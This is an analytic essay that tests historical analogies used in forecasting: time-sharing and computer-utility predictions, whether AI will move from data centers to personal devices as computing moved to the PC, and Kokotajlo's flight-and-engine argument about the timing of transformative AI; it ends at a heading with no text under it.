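| Manley Irwin, Federal Communications Commission: data centers sell computing to the public somewhat as utilities sell electricity | 1976 | Customers were mostly businesses and institutions |
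| Peter Drucker, management writer: a typical large company is as unlikely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant | 1987 | Large companies owned many computers |
| GE: company-owned computers are as rare as company-owned power plants | About 1989 | Large companies owned many computers |
| Greenberger: online computing may be as common as the telephone was in 1964 | 2000 | About half as common |

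The revenue comparison is rough. INPUT estimated the figures for the early 1970s by working backwards from later data. Business Week put the market at only $20 million in 1968, so it probably used a narrower definition, which would make its forecast even less accurate. In *The Manager and the Moron*, Drucker (1967) allowed exceptions for institutions with extraordinary needs, such as MIT. For the last row, about four-fifths of American households had a telephone in 1964, and about 42 percent had internet access in 2000. American internet use passed 80 percent around 2012, so Greenberger's 36-year forecast was respectable, though about 12 years early.

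Remote computing revenue did grow quickly for a while, by about 23 percent a year between 1970 and 1980. In December 1980 INPUT predicted another 22 percent a year, to $11.4 billion in 1985, although it had published a study of personal computers in large corporations two months earlier. It expected processing services as a whole, which also included batch work, to grow by 17 percent a year, but later put the actual figure at 13 percent. Even the lower figure overstates the computer utility's success, because payroll and other specialized services kept growing while the original business of renting out computer time shrank.

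### Minicomputers and personal computers

Minicomputers, which were small and cheap enough for a single department, were the first to draw customers away from mainframes. History of Computer Communications reports that 91 new companies introduced minicomputers between 1968 and 1972. Around 1970, according to TIME, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little expected sales to grow fastest for the very largest and the smallest computers. This forecast was a better guide to the next decade than the analogy with power stations, because it allowed for the success of small computers.

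Telephone charges added to the problem, and could make time-sharing unprofitable once a terminal was more than about a hundred miles from the computer. Fano had already predicted that terminals and communications would come to cost more than the computing itself in most cases, though he did not treat this as an argument against the utility. Suppose computing makes up 80 percent of a bill and halves in cost every two years, while communications make up the other 20 percent and their cost stays the same. The two are equal after four years, and after ten years communications make up 89 percent of the bill. A customer with his own computer avoids most of the communications cost. The falling price of computing, which Greenberger had counted in the utility's favor, therefore seriously weakened the analogy with electricity.

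Personal computers completed the decline of time-sharing. According to *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*, Dan Bricklin thought of VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, when he had to choose between doing a business-school analysis by hand and using a clumsy time-sharing program. In Safari Books Online's *The VisiCalc Story*, Bricklin recalls that he met his partner Bob Frankston on a time-sharing project at MIT and that Frankston had worked for a time-sharing company. Frankston had also written a study called *The Computer Utility as a Marketplace for Computer Service*.

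TIME's *It's Not Easy Being Blue* (1986) reported that IBM alone had by then sold more than 3 million personal computers. Former time-sharing executives discussed their industry's collapse in the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009). Nick Rawlings of National CSS blamed the software, saying that nobody would pay even five dollars an hour to connect to a spreadsheet they could run on a desktop computer. Others pointed to minicomputers and to the growing number of people who knew how to run a computer. Most agreed that the internet came too late to be the cause. Companies that sold data, such as Interactive Data Corporation, survived because customers could not produce the data themselves.

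Time-sharing may still have had some of the effect its supporters expected. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) found in its appendix that, allowing for changes in prices and the economy, growth in computer shipments slowed from about 20 percent a year to 11 percent after 1965. The paper notes that this does not prove time-sharing was responsible. Companies were still buying more computers every year.

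### Cloud computing and the scoring problem

Cloud computing brought back much of the old business. Amazon and its rivals rented out computing power, and companies such as Salesforce sold access to programs they ran on their own machines. The internet had removed the long-distance telephone charges, and customers were tired of maintaining software on thousands of desktop computers. Large data centers also had economies of scale again, but of a different kind from Grosch's. According to The Shape of Code, the newer economies come from bulk discounts and spreading fixed costs over many systems.

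In 1979, fifteen years after Greenberger's article, the forecast was wrong. Time-sharing was growing, but companies were still buying computers, and the forecast looked even worse over the next decade. In 2009, after 45 years, it looked largely right about the direction of the industry, although most corporate computing had yet to move. Drucker's version is still wrong about ownership, because almost every office worker has a computer, but it does much better on where companies keep their data and run their largest programs.

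GE's 75 percent forecast raises the same difficulty. Most computers now support time-sharing in a technical sense, since nearly all modern operating systems divide a processor's time among many programs, and many can serve several users at once. But GE was forecasting the market in 1970, which the technique's later spread did not affect.

The fairest method is to score each forecast at its own deadline and record later success separately. Otherwise, a forecaster who gives no date can wait indefinitely for the forecast to come true. The reasons behind a forecast also need checking. The forecasters of the 1960s expected central computing to win because bigger machines were cheaper per calculation, but central computing returned after that had stopped being true. The electricity analogy therefore deserves some credit for the prediction but much less for the reasoning behind it.

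The forecast was eventually right, but that was also of little use to the people who had acted on it. At the 2009 workshop, Mike Wyman said the legacy of time-sharing was software sold as a service, while the historian Chris McDonald thought a new generation had probably rediscovered the idea independently. When the moderator asked whether the economics might turn against central computing again, Dick Bayles of National CSS answered "Probably not", but Rawlings pointed out that some companies were already building their own clouds.

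## Present-day AI as the mainframe era

Time-sharing companies lost their customers to the personal computer, and some forecasters expect the companies that run AI in large data centers to lose theirs in the same way. They compare today's AI services to the mainframes of the 1960s, and laptops and phones that run their own models to the personal computer. Their forecast, like the old forecasts of a computer utility, is mainly about the structure of an industry.

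### What the forecasters predict

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and director of AI at Tesla, made the comparison in a talk at the startup investor Y Combinator on June 17, 2025. According to *What's Software 3.0?* (2025), he compared today's language models to 1960s computing, when expensive central machines served many people through time-sharing. The resemblance is partly technical, since a data-center chip processes many users' requests together, much as MIT's mainframe divided its time among terminals. Karpathy thought that running AI on one's own machine did not yet make economic sense. He saw an early sign of change in the Mac mini, a small Apple desktop that suits some models, and told his audience that some of them might invent what came next. He gave no date or rate, so his comparison is closer to an illustration than a forecast.

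Ahn (2026) went further in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. He predicted that companies would keep training the most advanced models centrally, while the AI that people rely on every day "will increasingly reside on personal devices". He also expected more variety, because people and organizations would adapt models to their own needs. Investment firms with different models, for instance, would be less likely to make the same mistake at once. He gave no date either, and "increasingly" would be true even if the share of AI on devices rose only from 1 to 2 percent. The history of the PC is also weak support for variety, since most PCs ended up running Microsoft Windows. Phones that run adapted copies of the same few open-weight models could also make the same mistakes.

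The columnist Andy Kessler used the same history to forecast the end of the data-center boom. In *How the AI Boom Ends*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a 2026 column, he argued that chatbots and agents would move to PCs and phones, that prices would collapse, and that some data-center builders might default on their debts. Training and hard scientific problems would stay in data centers, just as IBM still sells mainframes. He said he couldn't tell when this would happen.

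An older version of the analogy has a different endpoint. In *Better Future through AI* (2019), Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues found the same four stages in the histories of computing and the web, and expected AI to go through them too.

| Stage | Computing | Web | AI (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization | IBM PC, 1981 | HTML, early 1990s | AI systems that work together |
| Usability | Apple Macintosh, 1984 | Style sheets, 1990s | AI that non-experts can use |
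| Consumerization | iPhone, 2007 | Social media, mid-2000s | AI applications that anyone can build |
| "Foundationalization" | Cloud computing, under way in 2019 | Digital economy, under way in 2019 | An economy based on AI |

They compared the AI of 2019 to computing in the 1970s or the web in the early 1990s, but did not date AI's stages. Computing took 26 years to get from the first stage to the third, and the web took about half as long. If AI entered its first stage in 2019, it would reach the third in 2045 at computing's pace, or in the early 2030s at the web's.

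AI has already moved faster than both, and it went through the stages in a different order. ChatGPT made AI usable by non-experts in November 2022, two years before Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to other software. By mid-2025 Karpathy had built a working iPhone app by describing what he wanted, without knowing the programming language. That is at least the beginning of the third stage, six years after the forecast.

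Miikkulainen and colleagues also followed computing past the PC, where Ahn's history ends, to the cloud. The cloud is a return to central machines, with a few large companies running much of the world's computing. The history of computing can therefore support opposite forecasts about where AI will run, depending on where that history stops.

### Choosing the date and the pace

As with the aviation analogy, the dates depend on the starting year and the pace that the forecaster chooses. If 2025 corresponds to 1965 and AI moves p times as fast, an event from year s of computing history has its counterpart in

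T(s) = 2025 + (s − 1965) / p

The last column of the table uses a different starting point, 1975 for 2019, which is one way to read the four-stage model.

| Event in computing | 2025 as 1965, same pace | 2025 as 1965, triple pace | 2019 as 1975, same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple II, 1977 | 2037 | 2029 | 2021 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 2041 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Amazon rents out computing, 2006 | 2066 | 2039 | 2050 |

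The AI counterpart of the Apple II arrives anywhere from 2021 to 2037, depending on the column, and the analogy gives no reason to prefer one column over another. Karpathy's "1960s" also covers ten years. If AI develops at the same pace as computing did, its Apple II falls in 2042 if 2025 corresponds to 1960, or in 2033 if it corresponds to 1969.

A forecaster can instead try to estimate the pace from a key variable. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) suggests energy efficiency. It reports that the computing a machine could do with a given amount of power doubled about every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2009, until a personal device could meet people's needs. That rate gives eight doublings, or a 256-fold improvement, between 1965 and the Apple II's release in 1977. The graphics processors that run AI have improved more slowly, doubling in efficiency every 2.7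 years, according to *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (Tunguz, 2026). At that rate, a 256-fold improvement from 2025 would take about 22 years, which would put AI's equivalent of the Apple II in 2047.

But AI models are also getting more efficient. Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided the accuracy of the best model that could run on a local machine by the power it used, and found a 5.3-fold improvement from 2023 to 2025. This is a doubling every ten months, which brings the date forward to about 2032.

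The faster rate can't continue for long on this measure. A factor of 3.1 in the improvement came from the rise in the share of test questions that the best local model answered well, from 23.2 to 71.3 percent. That share can rise by a factor of only 1.4 more before it reaches 100 percent. The remaining factor of 1.7 came from hardware, which doubles in efficiency about every 2.6 years, close to Tunguz's figure. Unless models of the same ability also start to need much less power, the measure will rise more slowly even if AI progress doesn't slow. The key variable is therefore a better basis for choosing a pace than the slogan, but it still leaves a range of 15 years.

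### Whether local models are good enough

Personal computers spread once a fairly cheap machine could do something new that people wanted, such as run a spreadsheet, even if it couldn't match a mainframe. For the analogy to hold, AI on personal devices has to do something new that people want at a fairly low price, even if it can't match larger AI systems.

AI models small enough to run on a powerful personal machine are getting close to handling simple questions well. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 such models on over a million questions, about half of them real messages to ChatGPT and most of the rest reasoning problems. The best single model could handle 71.3 percent of the questions. A perfect selector that picked the right local model for each question would raise that to 88.7 percent.

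Kessler wrongly attributed the higher figure to "a locally run small language model", when no single model achieved it. The standard for success was also lower than the figure suggests, because on the chat messages a local model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model but not the strongest model on sale. The best local model succeeded on 88.9 percent of the chat messages but only 64.9 percent of the reasoning problems.

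The best model in this test ran on an Apple desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory, hardly the equivalent of an Apple II. A much smaller model running on an iPhone 16 Pro answered 38 percent of a sample of questions correctly and took 37 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 seconds on the desktop. Phones have improved since then, and in September 2026, according to Kessler, the company PrismML compressed a model with 27 billion parameters to under 6 gigabytes, small enough for an expensive smartphone. The forecast depends heavily on how much ability the model lost in compression, which can't be determined from the file size.

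The lag behind the best models is short. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for the tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models of any size at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. More recent results for particular skills show lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a visual reasoning test on furniture assembly. These figures use different metrics, so they don't prove that the gap is widening.

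Even the four-month gap would be almost seven months if calculated from the rate at which the best score is rising. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points on its capabilities index, and it reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The IBM PC of 1981 sold in the millions even though it was roughly as fast as a top mainframe of the early 1960s, a lag of about 20 years. AI on personal machines lags the best AI in data centers by a year or less, so if adequate performance were all that mattered, a lot of AI use should already have moved to personal machines. Most people who use AI still use a data center, so something else must be holding the change back, most likely price.

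### The price of central AI

Time-sharing customers paid by the hour and for the telephone line, but AI users already have an internet connection, and many use AI for free. A subscription costs $20 to $200 a month, according to Ackerman (2026) in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*. A $2,500 graphics card costs as much as ten years of the cheapest subscription or about a year of the most expensive one, and the rest of the computer costs extra. Manufacturers now sell PCs designed for local AI, but the best versions are expensive because they have 128 gigabytes of memory.

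Memory has also become more expensive, whereas early buyers of personal computers could wait for parts to get cheaper. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites an estimate that contract prices for memory chips rose by 80 to 90 percent in one quarter, going into early 2026. Data centers need memory too, so the boom in central AI raises the price of the machines that would replace it if the analogy held. This difference from the mainframe era may last only a few years.

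Meanwhile, central AI has become cheaper very quickly. The price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the October 2026 prices of models that scored at least 50 percent on a test of agents. The cheapest model released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the cheapest released in July 2026 cost 11 cents, about 40 times less.

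The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast a slower decline, with the cost of running a trillion-parameter model falling by more than 90 percent between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.6-fold a year. The two rates are compatible because Gartner holds model size fixed, while smaller models keep catching up with the performance of larger ones.

Falling prices can keep AI in data centers as easily as they can move it to devices, though forecasters often treat them as evidence of a move to devices. Kessler points out that some Chinese open-weight models cost 6 to 12 cents per million tokens, while comparable American ones cost $1 to $2, and that American companies' share of the OpenRouter market has fallen from 70 to 30 percent in a year. OpenRouter passes requests to models that run on servers, so its customers have switched to cheaper suppliers without moving any of the work to their own machines.

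Small models are ambiguous in the same way. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million questions, sending each one to a small local model when possible and to a large central model otherwise. This cut costs by 59 percent with a selector that was right 80 percent of the time. They attribute most of the savings to the smaller models, not to the local hardware. An AI company could therefore get much of the same benefit by running small models in its own data center, and companies already sell such models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs about a fifth as much as GPT-5.5, the flagship OpenAI released eleven weeks earlier. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Luna did better than GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 tests that OpenAI reported for both, including 7 of 10 tests of professional and agentic work, but much worse at finding details in long documents.

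Data centers are also more efficient. Grosch's law had broken down by the 1980s, but AI still has a comparable advantage of scale. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the same models on data-center chips and Apple's chip, the data-center chips got 1.4 to 7.4 times as much accuracy per unit of power or energy, even when they handled one question at a time. Batching 64 questions improved energy efficiency another 12- to 20-fold. A personal device has few questions to batch because it serves one person. By their figures, a busy Nvidia chip was about 31 times as efficient as the Apple desktop when running the strongest local model.

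But this advantage matters more to a company that answers billions of questions than to someone who already owns a suitable computer. By the same figures, the Apple chip used about 4.7 watt-hours per question, so at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, a thousand questions cost 80 cents in electricity. For an individual, the main obstacle is the price of the machine. Once many people have bought machines with enough memory for other reasons, running AI on them will cost almost nothing extra. I think this is the most plausible way for the analogy to hold.

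### New uses for AI on personal devices

A local model also needs to be better than a central one at something. Privacy is the obvious candidate, since data that stays on the device can't leak from a company's servers. Ahn mentions health care and education, where people have good reasons to care about privacy. Local models also work without a connection, and nobody can withdraw them or raise their price.

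In January 2026, an AI agent then called Clawdbot became popular and set off a rush to buy Mac minis, according to TMTPost's article *端侧 AI“小时代”* (the "little era" of on-device AI). Buyers wanted a separate computer for an AI that was always ready to work. They resembled the hobbyists who bought the first personal computers, but the agent could also use models in the cloud, so running it on a Mac mini did not necessarily move any work out of data centers. TMTPost concluded that the big era of on-device AI was still to come.

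Karpathy pointed out that governments and large companies got the first computers and ordinary people waited decades for theirs, whereas language models reached ordinary people almost at once and governments and companies have been slower to adopt them. This difference makes new uses harder to find. Ahn credits the PC with letting many more people use computers, but central AI already has more than a billion users, whose phones and laptops serve as terminals. A local model therefore has to appeal to people who already have a good alternative, which most PC buyers in 1981 did not.

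### Three objections and their replies

The best models keep improving, and many customers want the best. If what people ask of AI rises as fast as the leading models improve, a device that is a year behind will stay a year behind. *The Price of Progress* supports this objection, finding that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. Usage data are also consistent with it. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to a figure cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. If customers had stayed with models of the same quality while prices fell 5- to 10-fold, that growth would have left revenue at 0.7 to 1.4 times its earlier level. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over a similar period. The comparison is rough because it involves two different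 companies, but it suggests that people put much of the money they save from lower prices into better models.

The reply is that many tasks don't get harder. A local model that can write a good cover letter this year will still be able to next year, whatever the best model can do by then. If devices lag by a year, each new ability is available only from data centers for about a year, after which they have to compete with machines their customers own. Kessler adds that rising demand may not save the data centers, since a 90 percent fall in price requires ten times as much use to keep revenue level. Both sides could be right about different tasks, with everyday questions moving to devices and the most profitable work staying in data centers.

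Agents are a bigger problem for local AI. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that an agent used about a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code or a single reasoning question. Most of these are input tokens, because the agent rereads the whole history of its work at every step. Using more tokens did not reliably produce better work, and agents in expensive runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, so some of the increase is waste that developers may remove.

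If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, and chips double in efficiency every 2.7 years, a device could handle 1,000 times as much work in about five years. If an agent needs about 1,000 times as much computation as a simple chat, a machine that could handle the chat in 2025 could run the agent's workload around 2030, though it would also need a model good enough to act as an agent. In a small test of 245 agent tasks by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the best local setup completed 37.5 percent of one set and 14.2 percent of the other. The same model scored only about 2 points higher on servers, but it ran 11 times as fast.

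Agents could also give people a reason to use personal machines. An agent needs an ordinary computer to edit files and run programs, and the computer's share of the total cost grows as tokens get cheaper. Li and colleagues found that this share was 16 percent for one OpenAI model and 74 percent for a cheaper one. People who own a PC already have such a computer. But an agent's computer sits idle while the agent waits for the model, so Li and colleagues built a system that lets many agents share one server, much as time-sharing let many people at terminals share one mainframe. The system did 3.8 to 10 times as much work as one that reserves resources for each agent.

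The last objection is that personal computing partly returned to central servers with the cloud, which a comparison that stops in 1981 leaves out. If AI is now where computing was in 1965 and develops three times as fast, the move to devices begins around 2029 and the return to the cloud around 2039. AI may also skip the personal stage altogether, because it already has cheap, fast connections, and the lack of these in the 1970s did much to make personal computers attractive.

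This objection is weaker against Ahn's version than against Kessler's, because Ahn only claims that everyday AI will move while training stays central. The cloud did not replace personal devices either. A phone today does far more computing than a 1981 PC and also depends on distant servers all day. AI computing could easily be divided in a similar way.

### What would count against the analogy by 2030

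Data-center spending is a poor test of the analogy. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in the whole year. This shows that they don't expect their customers to leave soon. But if AI is repeating the history of computing from 1965 onward at three times the pace, the end of 2030 corresponds to the early 1980s. Remote computing grew quickly until then, so the analogy implies that central AI will keep growing until about 2030. Growth until then would count only against Kessler's suggestion that data centers might peak as early as 2027.

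The analogy's mechanism, that people start to use their own machines once those are good enough and cheap enough, is easier to test than its date. Suppose that by the end of 2030 an ordinary new laptop, bought for other purposes, can run a single model that answers 90 percent of the 2025 test questions well. If people still send 90 percent of their everyday questions to a data center, and no popular application depends on a local model, the analogy's central prediction has failed. Both 90 percent thresholds are judgment calls, but a forecaster who prefers different ones can set them now.

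If ordinary laptops still can't pass that test in 2030, that would count against the triple-pace version but leave slower versions possible, including the one that puts AI's Apple II in 2037. If local models answer most everyday questions by then, Ahn will have been right, even if data centers are also busier than ever. Someone would have to collect the data, since the use of a model on a laptop isn't billed or reported to anyone. Researchers could survey households about where their AI runs, although many people may not know.

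## Two analogies with flight that disagree about human-level AI

The history of flight also appears in forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of thinking. In 2020 the roboticist Rodney Brooks used it in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* to argue that human-level AI is a very long way off. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, published in January 2021, used it to argue that AI powerful enough to transform the world might be close.

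### Birds, brains and engines

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought advanced AI must be decades away because the human brain is complicated, efficient and poorly understood. He imagines a skeptic in the late 1800s making the same case about birds. The skeptic's doubts were reasonable, but people still flew in 1903. At the time of the doubts, nobody knew how a buzzard soared for miles without flapping, or how birds kept their balance in gusty air. Feathers might have mattered in ways no drawing of a wing could capture, and evolution had needed an enormous number of generations to produce them.

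The argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution tends to produce designs that are complicated, efficient and hard to understand, even when a simple, wasteful design would work.
2. The brain would therefore look just as complicated if a simple design ten times its size could do the same things.
3. So the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard it is to build advanced AI.
4. Some problems have a key variable, and the more of it engineers have, the less clever their designs need to be. For flight it was engine power per unit of weight.
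5. For AI, the key variables seem to be the size of the neural network (a program made of many simple connected units) and how long it trains. Both depend on computing power.
6. People first flew at about the time their engines matched bird muscle. By analogy, transformative AI may arrive within a few years of the first computers that can train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

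"Transformative" AI need not match people at everything. Kokotajlo would count a sufficiently powerful research tool.

The second step depends on the pressures that shaped the brain. A brain ten times as big would use ten times as much energy, slow the animal down and make birth even more difficult. A childhood ten times as long would expose the young to predators for longer. Natural selection also already acts on millions of individuals, so clever refinements take almost no extra resources, and much of the brain's complexity may exist to make animals want to reproduce rather than to make them smart. An AI company can use a wasteful design as long as it can pay for the electricity.

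Someone could accept the first three steps and still expect AI to take a long time for other reasons. Kokotajlo is much more confident in these steps than in the forecast. He calls flight "weak evidence" for the forecast because it is only one case, and he would like someone to study other inventions that have an obvious natural counterpart.

Nuclear fusion is one such case, and it shows how easily a forecaster can choose the wrong milestone. The center of the Sun is about 15 million degrees Celsius. A machine at Princeton passed 60 million in 1978, yet nobody has built a fusion power plant. One reason is that a cubic meter of the Sun's core gives off only a few hundred watts. The Sun produces so much power because it is enormous, but a power plant is far smaller and has to produce much more power per cubic meter.

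Kokotajlo also says that a good argument against early AI would have to show that transformative AI needs some property of the brain, and that engineers won't get that property soon after they have enough computing power. He sketches one such argument, about data efficiency. People learn from far fewer examples than AI does, and an AI that learns slowly could not manage a corporation, design chips or write papers on AI theory, because the world would change before it had enough experience. He thought this was a good argument but did not accept it, because he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that flight control would take decades to work out.

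### The engine data

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he had any figures. He then looked up the Wrights' engine, found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle, and hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect data on other engines. Their graph shows the ratio rising over time and reaching the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flight. He counts this as two successful predictions, but he already knew when the Wrights had flown, so he was only predicting what the engine data would show. The predictions are still some evidence for his guess, because the data could have contradicted it.

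The data have gaps because Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, including its wheels, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up half of that weight. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species, but Kokotajlo thinks the graph would look basically the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful for their weight.

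Figures from the time allow a rough check. Introducing a lecture by Wilbur Wright in Chicago in September 1901, the engineer Octave Chanute described how much lighter engines had become in 15 years (Wright 1901, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*). The table adds two engines from 1903. The Wrights' engine weighed 152 pounds, plus 18 for the magneto that supplied its spark, and produced 12 horsepower, according to *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications*. The figure for the other engine, which belonged to their rival Samuel Langley, comes from Google Arts & Culture.

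| Engine | Date | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotive | About 1886 | 200 |
| Lightest steam engine (marine) | About 1886 | 60 |
| Gas engines | 1901 | 12.5–15 |
| Lightest steam engines | 1901 | 10 |
| Wright brothers | 1903 | About 14 |
| Langley | 1903 | 2.4 |

The lightest steam engines improved sixfold in 15 years, so their power-to-weight ratio doubled about every 5.8 years. If the figure for bird muscle is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date therefore moves by about six years. An error of that size doesn't undermine Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that engines determined the decade in which people flew. He thinks insight and experiment determined who did it.

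However, a forecaster who looked only at this variable in 1901 would have chosen steam, which was still ahead of gasoline by Chanute's figures but turned out to be a dead end for aircraft.

The physics of level flight explains why power-to-weight matters and also why matching bird muscle was not a fixed threshold. The power an airplane needs for each unit of its total weight is

P / W = v / (η · L/D)

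Here v is its speed, η is the share of engine power that the propellers turn into useful work, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, which depends mostly on the wings. The Wrights' airplane weighed 62.5 pounds for each horsepower, so at about 30 miles an hour, η · L/D was about 5. If their wings and propellers together had been half as efficient, they would have needed 24 horsepower instead of 12.

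Better wings can even make up for an engine with a much lower power-to-weight ratio than a bird's muscles. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, but in 1979 Bryan Allen pedaled the Gossamer Albatross, an extremely light aircraft with very long wings, across the English Channel. When flight became possible therefore depended on builders' knowledge of wings as well as on engines.

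### Why Langley failed with the better engine

Langley headed the Smithsonian Institution and had $50,000 from the War Department. The Wrights had a bicycle business that brought in an average of at most about $3,000 a year, according to Hobbs in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*. Langley's engine produced 52.4 horsepower and had nearly six times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights'. The exact ratio is uncertain because, as Hobbs warns, records of the Wrights' engines only sometimes include accessories such as the radiator. But Langley's engine was clearly far better, and he would have flown first if power-to-weight had been enough.

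His aircraft, the Great Aerodrome, crashed into the Potomac River at launch on October 7, 1903, and again on December 8, nine days before the Wrights flew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* describes a photograph of one launch showing the machine almost vertical, with its rear crushed.

Langley had flown unpiloted models successfully, including a 25-pound steam-powered one that covered 3,300 feet in about 90 seconds in May 1896. The curator Peter Jakab explains in Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* that Langley built the full-size version by simply enlarging the models. But if every dimension is four times as large, the aircraft weighs 64 times as much, while the cross-section of each strut is only 16 times as large, so each strut bears four times the stress. Langley also misunderstood drag, believing that an aircraft needed less power the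 faster it flew. This may help explain why he concentrated on the engine.

The Aerodrome was also very hard to steer. Its tail moved only up and down, and its rudder was in the middle of the body, where it had little effect. In 1914 the manufacturer Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over their patent, rebuilt the Aerodrome with changes to show that it could have flown. With the original engine, which by then produced about 35 horsepower, it stayed up for about five seconds at most. With an 80-horsepower engine, its pilots still could not turn it by more than a few degrees. The Wrights' second airplane had 18 horsepower, and in 1904 it flew for five minutes and circled the field four times.

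In his 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright had divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering, and said that people had already solved the first two "to a certain extent". A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground years earlier but failed because nobody could balance it. Several builders had made engines that weighed half as much per horsepower as he thought necessary. Once someone worked out balance and steering, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

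Wright thought progress had been slow because nobody had enough practice. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides before he died in a crash in 1896, but spent only about five hours in the air. The Wrights planned to practice for hours at a time by flying a tethered glider in a strong wind. In 1900 they managed about two minutes of gliding, because the glider lifted much less than they had expected from published tables. In a 25-mile-an-hour wind it had to tilt nearly 20 degrees to carry a man, compared with the 3 degrees they had planned for in a somewhat weaker wind. Wright had been too optimistic about wings as well, and the brothers later built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements.

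The Wright brothers' method of control worked from the start. They twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, whereas Lilienthal had shifted his weight. They built an engine only after their 1902 glider had succeeded, and had it running about two months after they started work on it. It produced 12 horsepower, though they had designed it for 8. According to NASA, they still needed until 1905 to solve all the problems of their powered airplane.

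Kokotajlo can accept most of this history. He says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful, so he grants that a better engine does not make up for a bad design. The Wrights' work also partly supports him, because two men with little money worked out control within a few years. But they did it on gliders, which had no engines, so light engines did not make control easier. If nobody had worked on control as seriously as they did, a forecast based on engine data might have been wrong about the decade.

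That probably would not have happened. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906 with an engine of about 50 horsepower, and in 1908 Henri Farman flew the first officially observed one-kilometer circle in Europe. These flights fit the claim about the decade, but they aren't an independent test of it because the Europeans knew about the Wrights' gliders. The gap between the two flights also suggests that builders found it easier to leave the ground than to turn.

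Kokotajlo made a similar mistake himself. To show that enough power makes flight easy, he described a simple craft with rotors and a low center of gravity. He later acknowledged that a low center of gravity does not stabilize such a craft. The craft would need some other means of control, however powerful its engine.

### How often evolution produced flight and intelligence

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, while human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once. Readers of the essay objected that flight may therefore be a much easier problem, and a poor guide to AI.

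One reply is that intelligence is a set of abilities, such as memory, planning and fast learning, and that many of them evolved more than once. Dolphins, for instance, can learn a new game from a trainer within minutes. But several species could have inherited the same ability from one ancestor, in which case it evolved only once.

Ravens plan ahead and crows use tools, although their brains look very different from ours. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived 320 million years ago. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes studies that tracked brain cells in chickens, mice and lizards by the genes each cell was using. One team found that the circuits behind complex thinking are very similar in adult birds and mammals but develop at different times, in a different order and in different parts of the brain. Another team found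 that birds and mammals build these circuits from different types of neuron. These findings are the best evidence so far that the two groups evolved the circuits independently, though a third study found that they share some of the DNA that controls how these brain regions develop. Octopuses, which solve puzzles and unscrew jars, evolved their intelligence separately from both birds and mammals.

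These findings fit Kokotajlo's view that there is more than one way to build a clever brain. They don't fully answer the objection, because crows haven't done anything like theoretical physics, and getting from a crow's intelligence to a physicist's may be the hard part.

The fact that this step happened only once is also weak evidence. The first species to take it would initially be the only one, and humans have existed for far too short a time for a second species to catch up. We also can't infer much from evolution's record about what engineers can do. No animal ever evolved radio communication, but Guglielmo Marconi was sending signals across the Atlantic within 15 years of Heinrich Hertz's first experiments with radio waves.

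### Brooks and the Moon

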